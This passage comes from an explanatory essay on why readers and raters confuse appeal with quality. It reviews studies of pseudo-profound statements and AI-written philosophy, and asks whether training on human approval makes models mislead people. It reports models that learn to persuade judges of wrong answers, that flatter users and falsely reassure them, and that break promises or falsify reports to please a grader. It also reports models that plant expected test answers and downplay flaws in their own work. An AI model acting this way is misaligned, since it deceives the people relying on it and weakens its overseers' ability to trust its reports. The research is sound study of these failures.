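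Changing the threshold does affect how informative each verdict is. Sceptics are 1.67 times as likely to call a meaningful statement profound as an empty one (50% against 30%), while for generous readers the ratio is 1.4. A sceptic's praise is therefore somewhat better evidence of depth, but a sceptic's dismissal is weaker evidence of emptiness by the same amount, because sceptics also dismiss many meaningful statements.

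Pennycook and colleagues collected ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, so they used a simpler measure of discernment. They subtracted each person's average rating of the nonsense from their average for the motivational quotations. Rating everything a point higher doesn't change this score.

There is fairly good evidence that some people are generous raters in general. People who rated the nonsense highly tended to rate the quotations highly too, with correlations of 0.38 in study 3 and 0.43 in study 4. In study 3, most participants did not find mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" profound, and 80% of the ratings for these were 1. But 22 of the 114 participants found such statements at least somewhat profound. These participants also rated the nonsense higher than the others did, and they did worse on the reasoning test.

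The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this readiness in 1949, when he gave each of his students a personality sketch that he said was theirs alone. In fact they all received the same 13 vague statements from an astrology book, such as "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Even the most sceptical student accepted eight of them. The statements had meaning, and most were probably true of most students, but the students were wrong to think that the sketch revealed anything about them in particular.

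The evidence on discernment is weaker. In study 3, reflective thinkers showed a larger gap between their ratings of real quotations and nonsense (a correlation of 0.23). In study 4 the correlation fell to 0.10, which could easily be chance. It reached 0.19 only after the researchers excluded people who had heard of Chopra. Reflective thinkers in study 4 also rated the real quotations slightly lower, as one would expect if they were partly stricter raters overall. Pennycook and colleagues say their results "modestly support" the idea that people differ in their ability to detect nonsense, which is about right.

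Even the gap in study 3 may not reflect attention to meaning. The motivational quotations were in plain language ("A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence"), while the nonsense was full of New Age vocabulary. A reader who simply disliked that vocabulary would get a high discernment score without considering what the sentences meant. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets should match more closely. Reacting to vocabulary is less likely to help in judging serious work, where an empty paper and a good one are likely to use the same terms.

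A single sentence also gives readers very little to check, because it contains no argument whose logic could fail. The raters were students and online workers who faced no penalty for wrong answers. Researchers have since tested language models on the same statements. Other experiments used longer material or better-trained readers to test what makes poor content look better than it is.

### Equations and brain scans

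Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science in mid-career, came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, recruited online. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects," with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract described any sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for. Participants then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

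| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain is small compared with the variation between people, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The medical group had only 16 participants, so its result is weak evidence. But the difference between fields is hard to attribute to chance, and general research experience didn't reduce the effect. People who had read more than 100 papers were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson notes that the scientists may have differed from the others in something besides mathematical training.

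It may be reasonable to think better of a study because its authors can build a mathematical model. A reader who can't follow an equation can only ignore it or treat it as a sign of competence, and in published research it may often be a fair sign. But anyone can add an equation, and a reader who can't follow it can't tell whether it belongs there. The editors of *Social Text* were in much the same position with the physics in Sokal's paper.

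Irrelevant neuroscience has a similar effect, and researchers have tested it far more often. In the original study, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave readers explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation came with or without a claim that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The claim located the effect in the brain but didn't explain why it happens. Adding it made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not to 48 experts, who liked good explanations less with the neuroscience added.

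Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in a lecture course at Göttingen, reported in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the explanation just described, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 rather than raising it, and the circular explanation scored close to zero either way. However, the results varied a lot between years, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part.

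The second test, an online study, used all 18 of Weisberg's findings and had 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. As in the original, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The basic effect replicates, though it isn't large. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation among laypeople. The effect was larger when the same people rated material both with and without the neuroscience, a comparison ordinary readers rarely get to make.

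Less expectedly, participants in the online study rated good explanations only slightly higher than circular ones, and the gap did not reliably widen with expertise. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20 on a seven-point scale with a maximum of 3. Some people with years in academia rated a mere restatement of the finding 2 or 3. Expertise therefore seemed to protect people against one particular lure without making them clearly better at recognising an explanation that explains nothing. But in an earlier study that Väth and colleagues describe, experts rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 on average, so it is still unclear how much expertise helps.

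People prefer explanations that attach an uninformative label to what they explain, and they also prefer longer explanations, according to research summarised in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and two colleagues confirmed the preference for length among 322 people. However, Väth and colleagues point to several studies in which length alone could not account for the appeal of neuroscience.

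### A lecture about nothing

In the most famous demonstration, in the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give an hour-long lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education," a subject he knew nothing about. According to the statistics magazine Significance, the organisers introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority who had studied under the mathematician John von Neumann. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reports that he gave the talk three times to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals. It consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and unrelated references, followed by half an hour of discussion. The listeners found it clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

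*The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes the researchers' hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned something even if its content is meaningless. The original demonstration can't establish much about how well audiences tell sound lectures from meaningless ones, because no audience heard the same actor give a sound lecture. A follow-up experiment, whose abstract the magazine Discover reprinted, supplied that comparison by showing 207 students lectures that varied in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was. The students then took a 26-item test. When the delivery was dull, students rated lectures with more content higher. When it was seductive, the amount of content didn't affect the ratings, though it still affected the test scores.

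In signal detection terms, a charming lecturer did more than lower the students' threshold for rating a lecture highly. Judging by their ratings, charm removed their ability to tell lectures with substance from empty ones. Yet the seductive lectures also led to better test results. Since delivery can help students learn, it is harder to tell people to ignore it.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* reports a 2014 replication that used the original video and found high ratings in every sample. The researchers tested several explanations, including that audiences agree with whatever a questionnaire says, that they didn't know the subject, and that they were deferring to a supposed world authority. This time the researchers also asked the students directly what they had learned. The students said they had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned much. Some of what looks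 like gullibility in the original study may therefore have come from a questionnaire that measured enjoyment. A judge may notice that a piece of work is thin and still rate it highly if nobody asks about its substance.

### When difficult writing helps and when it hurts

The Dr. Fox lecture suggested to Armstrong that academics gain prestige from being hard to understand. He first compared ten management journals and found that the less readable ones tended to have more prestige, with a correlation of about 0.7. But prestigious journals may cover harder subjects, so he also rewrote the conclusions of four published papers without changing their content. He made an easy version of all four by cutting unnecessary words and splitting long sentences, and a difficult version of two by doing the reverse. Thirty-two management professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence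 of the research from 1 to 7. They gave the easy versions lower ratings. In the largest drop, a paper scored 4.6 in its original form and 2.9 in the easy version.

This result doesn't quite show that obscure writing impresses readers, though people cite it as evidence of that. For both papers with a difficult version, the professors rated the original higher than the difficult one (3.9 against 3.6, and 4.3 against 4.1). The samples are tiny, but it seems more likely that the professors marked down prose that was too simple for an academic journal than that they rewarded prose that was hard to read.

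The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that when he replaced words in texts such as application essays with needlessly long synonyms, readers judged the writers to be less intelligent. He attributed this to the extra effort of reading. But those texts had a meaning that readers could still work out, whereas nonsense has no simpler version to compare it with.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote in 2010 that readers too often mistake their own failure to understand a text for depth in the text. He calls this the guru effect. When readers trust an author but can't work out the meaning, they may assume that the author had something important to say and that it was too difficult to put plainly. This assumption sounds reasonable and is sometimes right. Some great philosophers and physicists are very hard to follow, and readers who gave up on every obscure page would miss a good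 deal. Because patience with difficult work is sometimes rewarded, readers also extend it to nonsense by authors they trust.

A famous name seems to raise ratings in general. Pennycook and colleagues cite experiments in which readers thought more highly of poems that carried a prestigious attribution, and Eriksson cites similar findings about the prestige of researchers and their institutions. These results don't show that a name makes readers worse at detecting emptiness. If a name raises ratings of good and bad work equally, it only lowers the threshold for a high rating. The guru effect requires a name to raise ratings of obscure work more than those of clear work, because only obscure work leaves the reader to fill in the meaning.

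Whether empty writing strikes readers as deep probably depends most on what they do after failing to understand it. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that reflective people are more likely to consider that the statement may be at fault, rather than themselves. But a non-specialist reading real physics will fail to understand most of it, and in that case the fault usually is the reader's. Even Baez had to question the Bogdanov brothers about their pendulum before he could say whether the fault was in what they wrote or in his own understanding.

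## Does training on human approval make the problem worse?

The grievance studies hoaxers learned from reviewers how to write papers that journals would accept. Training an AI model on human approval is a similar process, with many thousands of ratings instead of a few dozen reviews. The people training the model don't want it to fool anyone, but it might learn to anyway, because a rating records only what the judge believes about the work.

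*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people evaluated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but on video this looked like a grasp, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### The mistakes that remain

The same thing can happen with written answers, because judges give higher ratings to answers that look right to them. Those answers probably are better most of the time. Training then makes the model produce more of whatever the highly rated answers had in common, which includes sound reasoning but also a confident tone or a missing caveat, if those raised the ratings. Mistakes become rarer when judges notice them and lower the rating, but nothing in the training removes the mistakes judges miss.

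Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in a batch of essays, and the judges catch 80 of them. Training then eliminates nine-tenths of the kind they catch and none of the kind they miss. A similar batch would now contain 28 mistakes, 8 that the judges catch and 20 that they miss. The essays are much better, but the judges now miss 71% of the mistakes instead of 20%, even though they are as careful as before. How well judges can tell good work from bad depends on the work as well as on the judges, and training has changed the work. This is one reason to expect that errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research.

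In this example, the number of hidden mistakes stays the same. Whether training can also add hidden mistakes, and make the work worse overall, depends on how the things that please judges relate to quality.

### Quality and appeal

A simple model makes this relationship explicit. Let

rating = quality + appeal

where quality is how good the answer really is, and appeal is everything else that affects the judge, such as fluency, length, or agreement with the judge's own views. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, and they are independent, so an answer's appeal gives no clue to its quality. The AI model writes 100 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Developers do sometimes select answers this way, and reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction by making highly rated answers more likely.

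The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If q is the spread (standard deviation) of quality and a is the spread of appeal, the rating has a spread of √(q² + a²), and each part contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance:

gain in quality = 2.5 × q² / √(q² + a²)

gain in appeal = 2.5 × a² / √(q² + a²)

| Spread of quality | Spread of appeal | Winner's gain in quality | Winner's gain in appeal | Quality's share of the gain in rating |
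|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 20% |

The first row resembles a task on which judges see quality fairly clearly, and the second a task on which they respond mostly to presentation. Quality rises in both, since even the second kind of judge does better than picking an answer at random. But in the second case, a developer who looks only at the ratings sees an improvement of 5.6 points, of which only 1.1 come from higher quality. Choosing from 10,000 answers instead of 100 would raise the gains to 1.7 in quality and 6.9 in appeal, and quality would still account for 20% of the total.

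Ratings also become less informative about the answers that win. In the second case, the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.45 across all the answers. If the developer repeats the selection for many questions and compares only the winners, the correlation falls to about 0.2. The winners all have high ratings, so the ratings don't reflect most of the remaining differences in quality.

Quality can fall in this model only if we add an assumption, such as that appeal and quality work against each other, for instance because an honest answer to a hard question needs qualifications that readers dislike. The winner's quality is then below average whenever the correlation between appeal and quality, ρ, is below −q/a. With an appeal spread of 2, this threshold is −0.5, and at a correlation of −0.7 the winner gains about 4.4 points of appeal and loses about 0.7 points of quality. With an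 appeal spread of 0.5, quality can't fall at any correlation.

Another possibility is that appeal takes less effort to produce than quality. Selection only chooses among answers the AI model already writes, but training changes what it writes. Suppose the model can put ten units of effort into an answer, each unit adds either one point of quality or three of appeal, and the rating is the sum of the two. If it splits its effort evenly, the rating is 5 + 15 = 20. Training for higher ratings would move all the effort into appeal, raising the rating to 30 and reducing quality from 5 to zero. In practice the shift would probably be partial, because a tenth reassuring phrase adds less to the rating than the first.

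Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that selecting for reward makes a trait more common if answers with that trait are over-represented among the most highly rated ones. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions on which the user had pushed for a wrong answer and used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answer made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

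Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts points for agreement, but developers can apply it only where they know the user's belief is false. For a disputed question in ethics, they would first have to settle the dispute.

### A test with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether this training misleads people. They distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a human judge approves of it, and what automatic score it gets during training. They were concerned that training raises the automatic score and, with it, human approval, without improving correctness.

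One task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model received a question with two possible answers, one of them wrong but tempting, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the other task, the model had to write a program that solves an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

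For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. In a pilot study for the programming task, human judges mostly wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

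Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own test cases. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

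| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, the judges did worse than chance after training. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

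The judges' comments suggest that both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained version stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible quotations and statistics. Programs written by the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on running tests. One faulty program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

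For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment needed questions with known answers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in philosophy or strategy. The time limits were tight, and few people could read the whole passage in three minutes. The models, Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder with about seven billion parameters each, are now several generations old.

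### What went wrong in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem when they tried to build on the experiment, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Their retrained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training, and they estimate that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

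Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text explains most of the gain. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or test the other reading reward. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about 30% of problem descriptions cut short. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the programming result.

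Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model deliberately, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The reading results are now weak evidence about ordinary training, where a competent developer would make sure the model could see the text it was answering questions about. They may be more relevant to tasks that are hard to supervise. A reward model that has never seen the story is in much the same position as a judge who has nothing to check a metaphysical argument against. The comparison isn't exact, because the model that wrote the answers usually lacked the necessary information too, whereas a capable AI system might know more than its judge.

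### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied models that did have the relevant information. They use "bullshit" in Frankfurt's broad sense, which covers much more than profound-sounding sentences. In their main experiment, an AI assistant advised shoppers who could see only the prices of three products. The researchers controlled the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. They compared small Llama models before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction.

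| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. To check whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities it assigned to the options as its beliefs. Its claims matched these beliefs less closely than before training, which suggests that it could still identify what was true but had become less likely to report it. False reassurance increased most when the model had no information. That is worrying for philosophy and forecasting, where often nobody has the answer.

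The researchers also counted kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric, the kind closest to pseudo-profound bullshit, increased by 39.8% in the shopping task and by less than 10% in two other sets of questions. It had no measurable effect on how well the shoppers chose. True but misleading statements did the most harm after training. An AI model labelled the text and usually agreed with the majority of human raters. But the raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

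### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these experiments, a model could have learned habits that pleased judges without representing the judges. A model that does represent its judge could also adapt to whatever a new judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 represents its judge, using versions saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities, so the results are only indirect evidence about training with human ratings.

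Asking a model whether it tries to please its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) isn't reliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. So the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse the two. None of the documents show how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows the leadership's wishes, and the second if it follows the grader.

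In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. Copies of a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when they had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they had learned that it rewards honesty. Copies of an early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A similar gap appeared in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training on harmless matters of coding style, though not equally in every test.

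Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed the models' behaviour. But they had tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they describe a late version of o3 that answered 4 when it received a request for a random odd number alongside a stray block of text in which a grader rewarded even ones.

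Even if a model trained on human approval can write good arguments, it has no incentive to prefer them to empty ones unless its grader can tell the difference.

### Real improvement and visible faults

Training on approval also makes models better, which is the main reason developers use it. The rise from 49% to 72% is good evidence, because the reward was based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, with no answer key. The sycophancy results are also encouraging. On most questions, correcting the user earned the higher average reward, even when the user had pushed for a wrong answer.

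Companies also have a commercial reason to fix faults that their customers notice. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. A shopper who buys a phone without the promised feature will soon find out, and a shop that gets enough complaints will probably retrain its assistant. The shop could also ask for ratings a month after the purchase instead of straight after the conversation.

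This pressure is weaker when a fault is hard to find. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current models routinely do to score well, including writing programs that contain the expected test answers and downplaying problems in their own work. An engineer can find the planted answers by reading the program, but a downplayed problem may be discovered only if somebody runs into it later. Developers usually check a few outputs by hand to see whether a model has really improved, but Wen and colleagues point out that the outputs can mislead developers as easily as anyone else.

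The case for relying on commercial pressure is weakest for work whose faults never become visible. If an essay on what we owe to future generations uses a key word in two senses and its readers don't notice, nothing happens later to reveal the mistake, and the developer gets no complaints to act on. Customers can't choose to pay more for a model that avoids such mistakes if they can't see the difference. If one model earns better ratings by leaving out the doubts that another model includes, the market will favour the first. OpenAI could reverse the flattering update because people recognised the flattery, but readers who are convinced by an essay that only seems deep have no reason to complain about it.

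## Can philosophers judge philosophy written by AI?

Professional philosophers should be among the hardest readers to fool with an essay that only seems deep, and they have been able to read machine-written philosophy for several years. But most of the evidence so far is about whether readers can tell who wrote a text, which has a ground truth that the quality of a philosophical argument usually lacks.

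### Picking out the real Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports an experiment with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had extra training on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best. Then 425 readers tried to find Dennett's answer among the five. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

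| Readers | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 5.08 out of 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 4.81 out of 10 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 1.20 out of 5 | 24% |

The 25 experts got 51% right, while the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts recognised Dennett's answer on some questions and guessed on the rest, they recognised it a little under 40% of the time. That estimate is too simple, because their mistakes weren't all random guesses. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one particular machine answer than chose Dennett's.

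Audiences who heard these results sometimes objected that the model might be repeating Dennett's own sentences. Schwitzgebel reports two checks in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022). A plagiarism detector found 5% similarity between the model's answers and the texts it compared them with, which is ordinary for original work. A direct search found only 21 matching strings of six words or more, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as a."

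So the model had learned to write new sentences that sounded like Dennett. As Schwitzgebel says, it doesn't follow that the model thinks like a philosopher. Nobody asked the readers which of the five answers was best. An expert who chose a machine's answer might have found a good argument in it or only recognised the style, and one who chose Dennett's might have gone by his vocabulary. One blog reader reported that for some questions none of the answers sounded like a human analytic philosopher, or even addressed the whole question directly, although Dennett had written one answer in each set.

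GPT-3 is now very old, and current models can write whole papers. Experts would probably find the same task harder today, but we can't learn from the experiment whether they would think the arguments were any better.

### The philosopher nobody could interview

In the winter of 2024–25, an AI-written book found a much larger audience. *Hypnocracy: Trump, Musk, and the New Architecture of Reality* first appeared in Italian as the work of Jianwei Xun, supposedly a philosopher born in Hong Kong and living in Berlin. Its credited translator, the Italian essayist and publisher Andrea Colamedici, had invented Xun and made the book with Claude and ChatGPT.

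The book argues that power now works through the stories people consume and share, rather than through oppression. *Authored Intelligence* (Cooley, 2025) summarises its claim that Trump and Musk multiply narratives so frantically that trying to verify any of them is futile. In February 2025 a speaker introduced the idea at a round table in Cannes on AI and democracy, and the Spanish newspaper El País reported on it. The book sold thousands of copies. Academics at the HEC business school in Paris cited it in their articles, according to Emilio Carelli, the director of the Italian magazine L'Espresso.

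*Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* (Limón, 2025) reports that Sabina Minardi, a journalist at L'Espresso, tried several times to interview Xun and eventually found that no such person existed. El País then withdrew its article. Xun's website now calls him a "distributed philosophical entity." As with the dog park paper, the exposure began when journalists looked for the author, and the published accounts mention nobody who had exposed the book by finding a flaw in its argument.

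Colamedici defends the book as an experiment. The revised website describes it as research on how people construct narratives and manipulate reality, and Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* reports his claim that he wanted to raise critical arguments and did not intend to deceive anyone. His denial is hard to reconcile with an invented biography, although an experiment on readers' trust may need some deception.

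It is unclear whether nonsense passed as depth here or Colamedici only concealed who had written the book. Sokal could say what was wrong with his article because he had put the errors there, whereas Colamedici stands by his book. A commenter on Language Log quotes him as saying that the book "said things that I myself believe in and have produced," and concludes that he is its author and Xun his pseudonym. Another commenter thought the case resembled Sokal's and that much contemporary philosophy is verbiage without content. A third pointed out that Lewis Carroll and Mark Twain were also pseudonyms, and wondered whether people objected to the false name, the collaboration, the AI or the deceit.

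The main thesis of *Hypnocracy*, that power works through stories and not through oppression, at least isn't empty. It is definite enough to have evidence against it, since some governments still jail journalists. It isn't very new, and Cooley notes that readers of Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) would find it familiar. Individual passages may still be worse than the thesis, but nobody seems to have questioned them as patiently as Baez questioned the Bogdanovs about their pendulum. For now, the book is much better evidence that readers will trust an invented author than that they can't recognise empty philosophy.

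### Why it might matter who wrote it

After the exposure, Carelli asked whether it matters that an AI helped write the book if its theses are correct. It probably doesn't matter to a reader who already knows they are correct, but readers have to decide what to read, and how carefully, before they know that.

Schwitzgebel argued on his blog in July 2026 that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions, and explained why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his argument at length. He argues that an article offers evidence for a view, and that where the article came from is evidence of how good that evidence is. He says the view is more likely to be worth thinking about if a human expert wrote the article than if an AI model produced exactly the same text. Readers already use a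 journal's name in this way. They have limited time and often know little about the details, so they need some guide to what to read, how much to check, and how far to let an author's wording and assumptions shape their own thinking.

Schwitzgebel thinks that an author's reading an AI's draft and agreeing with every word is worth much less than writing it, for two reasons. A reader easily accepts an approximate word where a writer would have had to look for the right one. Experts' word choices also reflect sensitivities they may be unaware of, so they can't check a draft for them, even though they would have phrased it slightly differently themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the quoted passages include no experiment comparing agreeing with a draft to writing one. Schwitzgebel isn't calling for a ban on all use of AI in writing.

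In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's role fell between composing the text and merely assenting to it. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" who helps to write a doctoral student's paper. On Schwitzgebel's account, Goldstein's expertise is a reason to take the thesis seriously, but less of a reason to trust the wording of a paragraph he only approved.

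Later that month the journal decided to stop publishing AI-authored work. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's explanation that journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to identify them. This reason would apply even if Claude's article were excellent.

### Sound arguments and good journals

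Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought this should settle the matter. Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would stop being worth reading if an AI had found it. Kris Rhodes answered that a reader has to decide whether to look at a purported proof before knowing whether the AI has proved anything.

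In mathematics that decision has become easier, because a computer can do much of the checking. Patrick Lin replied to Braham that philosophy rarely has answers anyone can verify, and that AI lets people produce arguments faster than anyone can respond to them. He therefore thinks it reasonable for busy readers to skip AI-written work altogether. Braham objected that philosophers can check quite a lot, such as whether one position collapses into another or whether Kant's different statements of his basic moral principle are equivalent. This is a fair correction, but such checks work much better for the relations between claims than for the claims people start from.

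Even a correct result may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the discussion, recalled a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, and only about ten were worth reading.

The other common reply to Schwitzgebel was that publication already provides the evidence he wants. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship helps when he finds an unpublished paper online. But he thinks publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author hardly matters.

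How much the author matters depends on how good the checking is. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of papers by human experts are good, compared with 3% of papers by AI. A check's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it passes good papers divided by the rate at which it passes bad ones.

| What the paper has passed | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is good if a human expert wrote it | Chance it is good if an AI wrote it |
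|---|---|---|---|
| A quick skim | 2 | 46% | 6% |
| Careful refereeing | 20 | 90% | 38% |
| Something close to a proof checker | 1,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Authorship makes an enormous difference after a skim but almost none after something like a proof check, which is why Braham's example is more persuasive about mathematics than about philosophy. Miller is right if refereeing at the best journals matches the third row, but the hoaxes give some reason to doubt that it does, and nobody knows the true ratio. The 3% figure could also go out of date quickly. If AI-written papers became as good on average as those by human experts, the two columns would be identical and Schwitzgebel's argument would lose its force.

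A commenter signing as "Grumpy Logician" told Miller that published papers vary greatly in quality, even at top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller replied that he would also rather read a philosopher he respects, but that he wasn't sure how much he should prefer an unknown human to an AI if both were published in the same journal. Neither point helps an editor who is still deciding whether to accept a paper, because the journal can't use its own acceptance as evidence.

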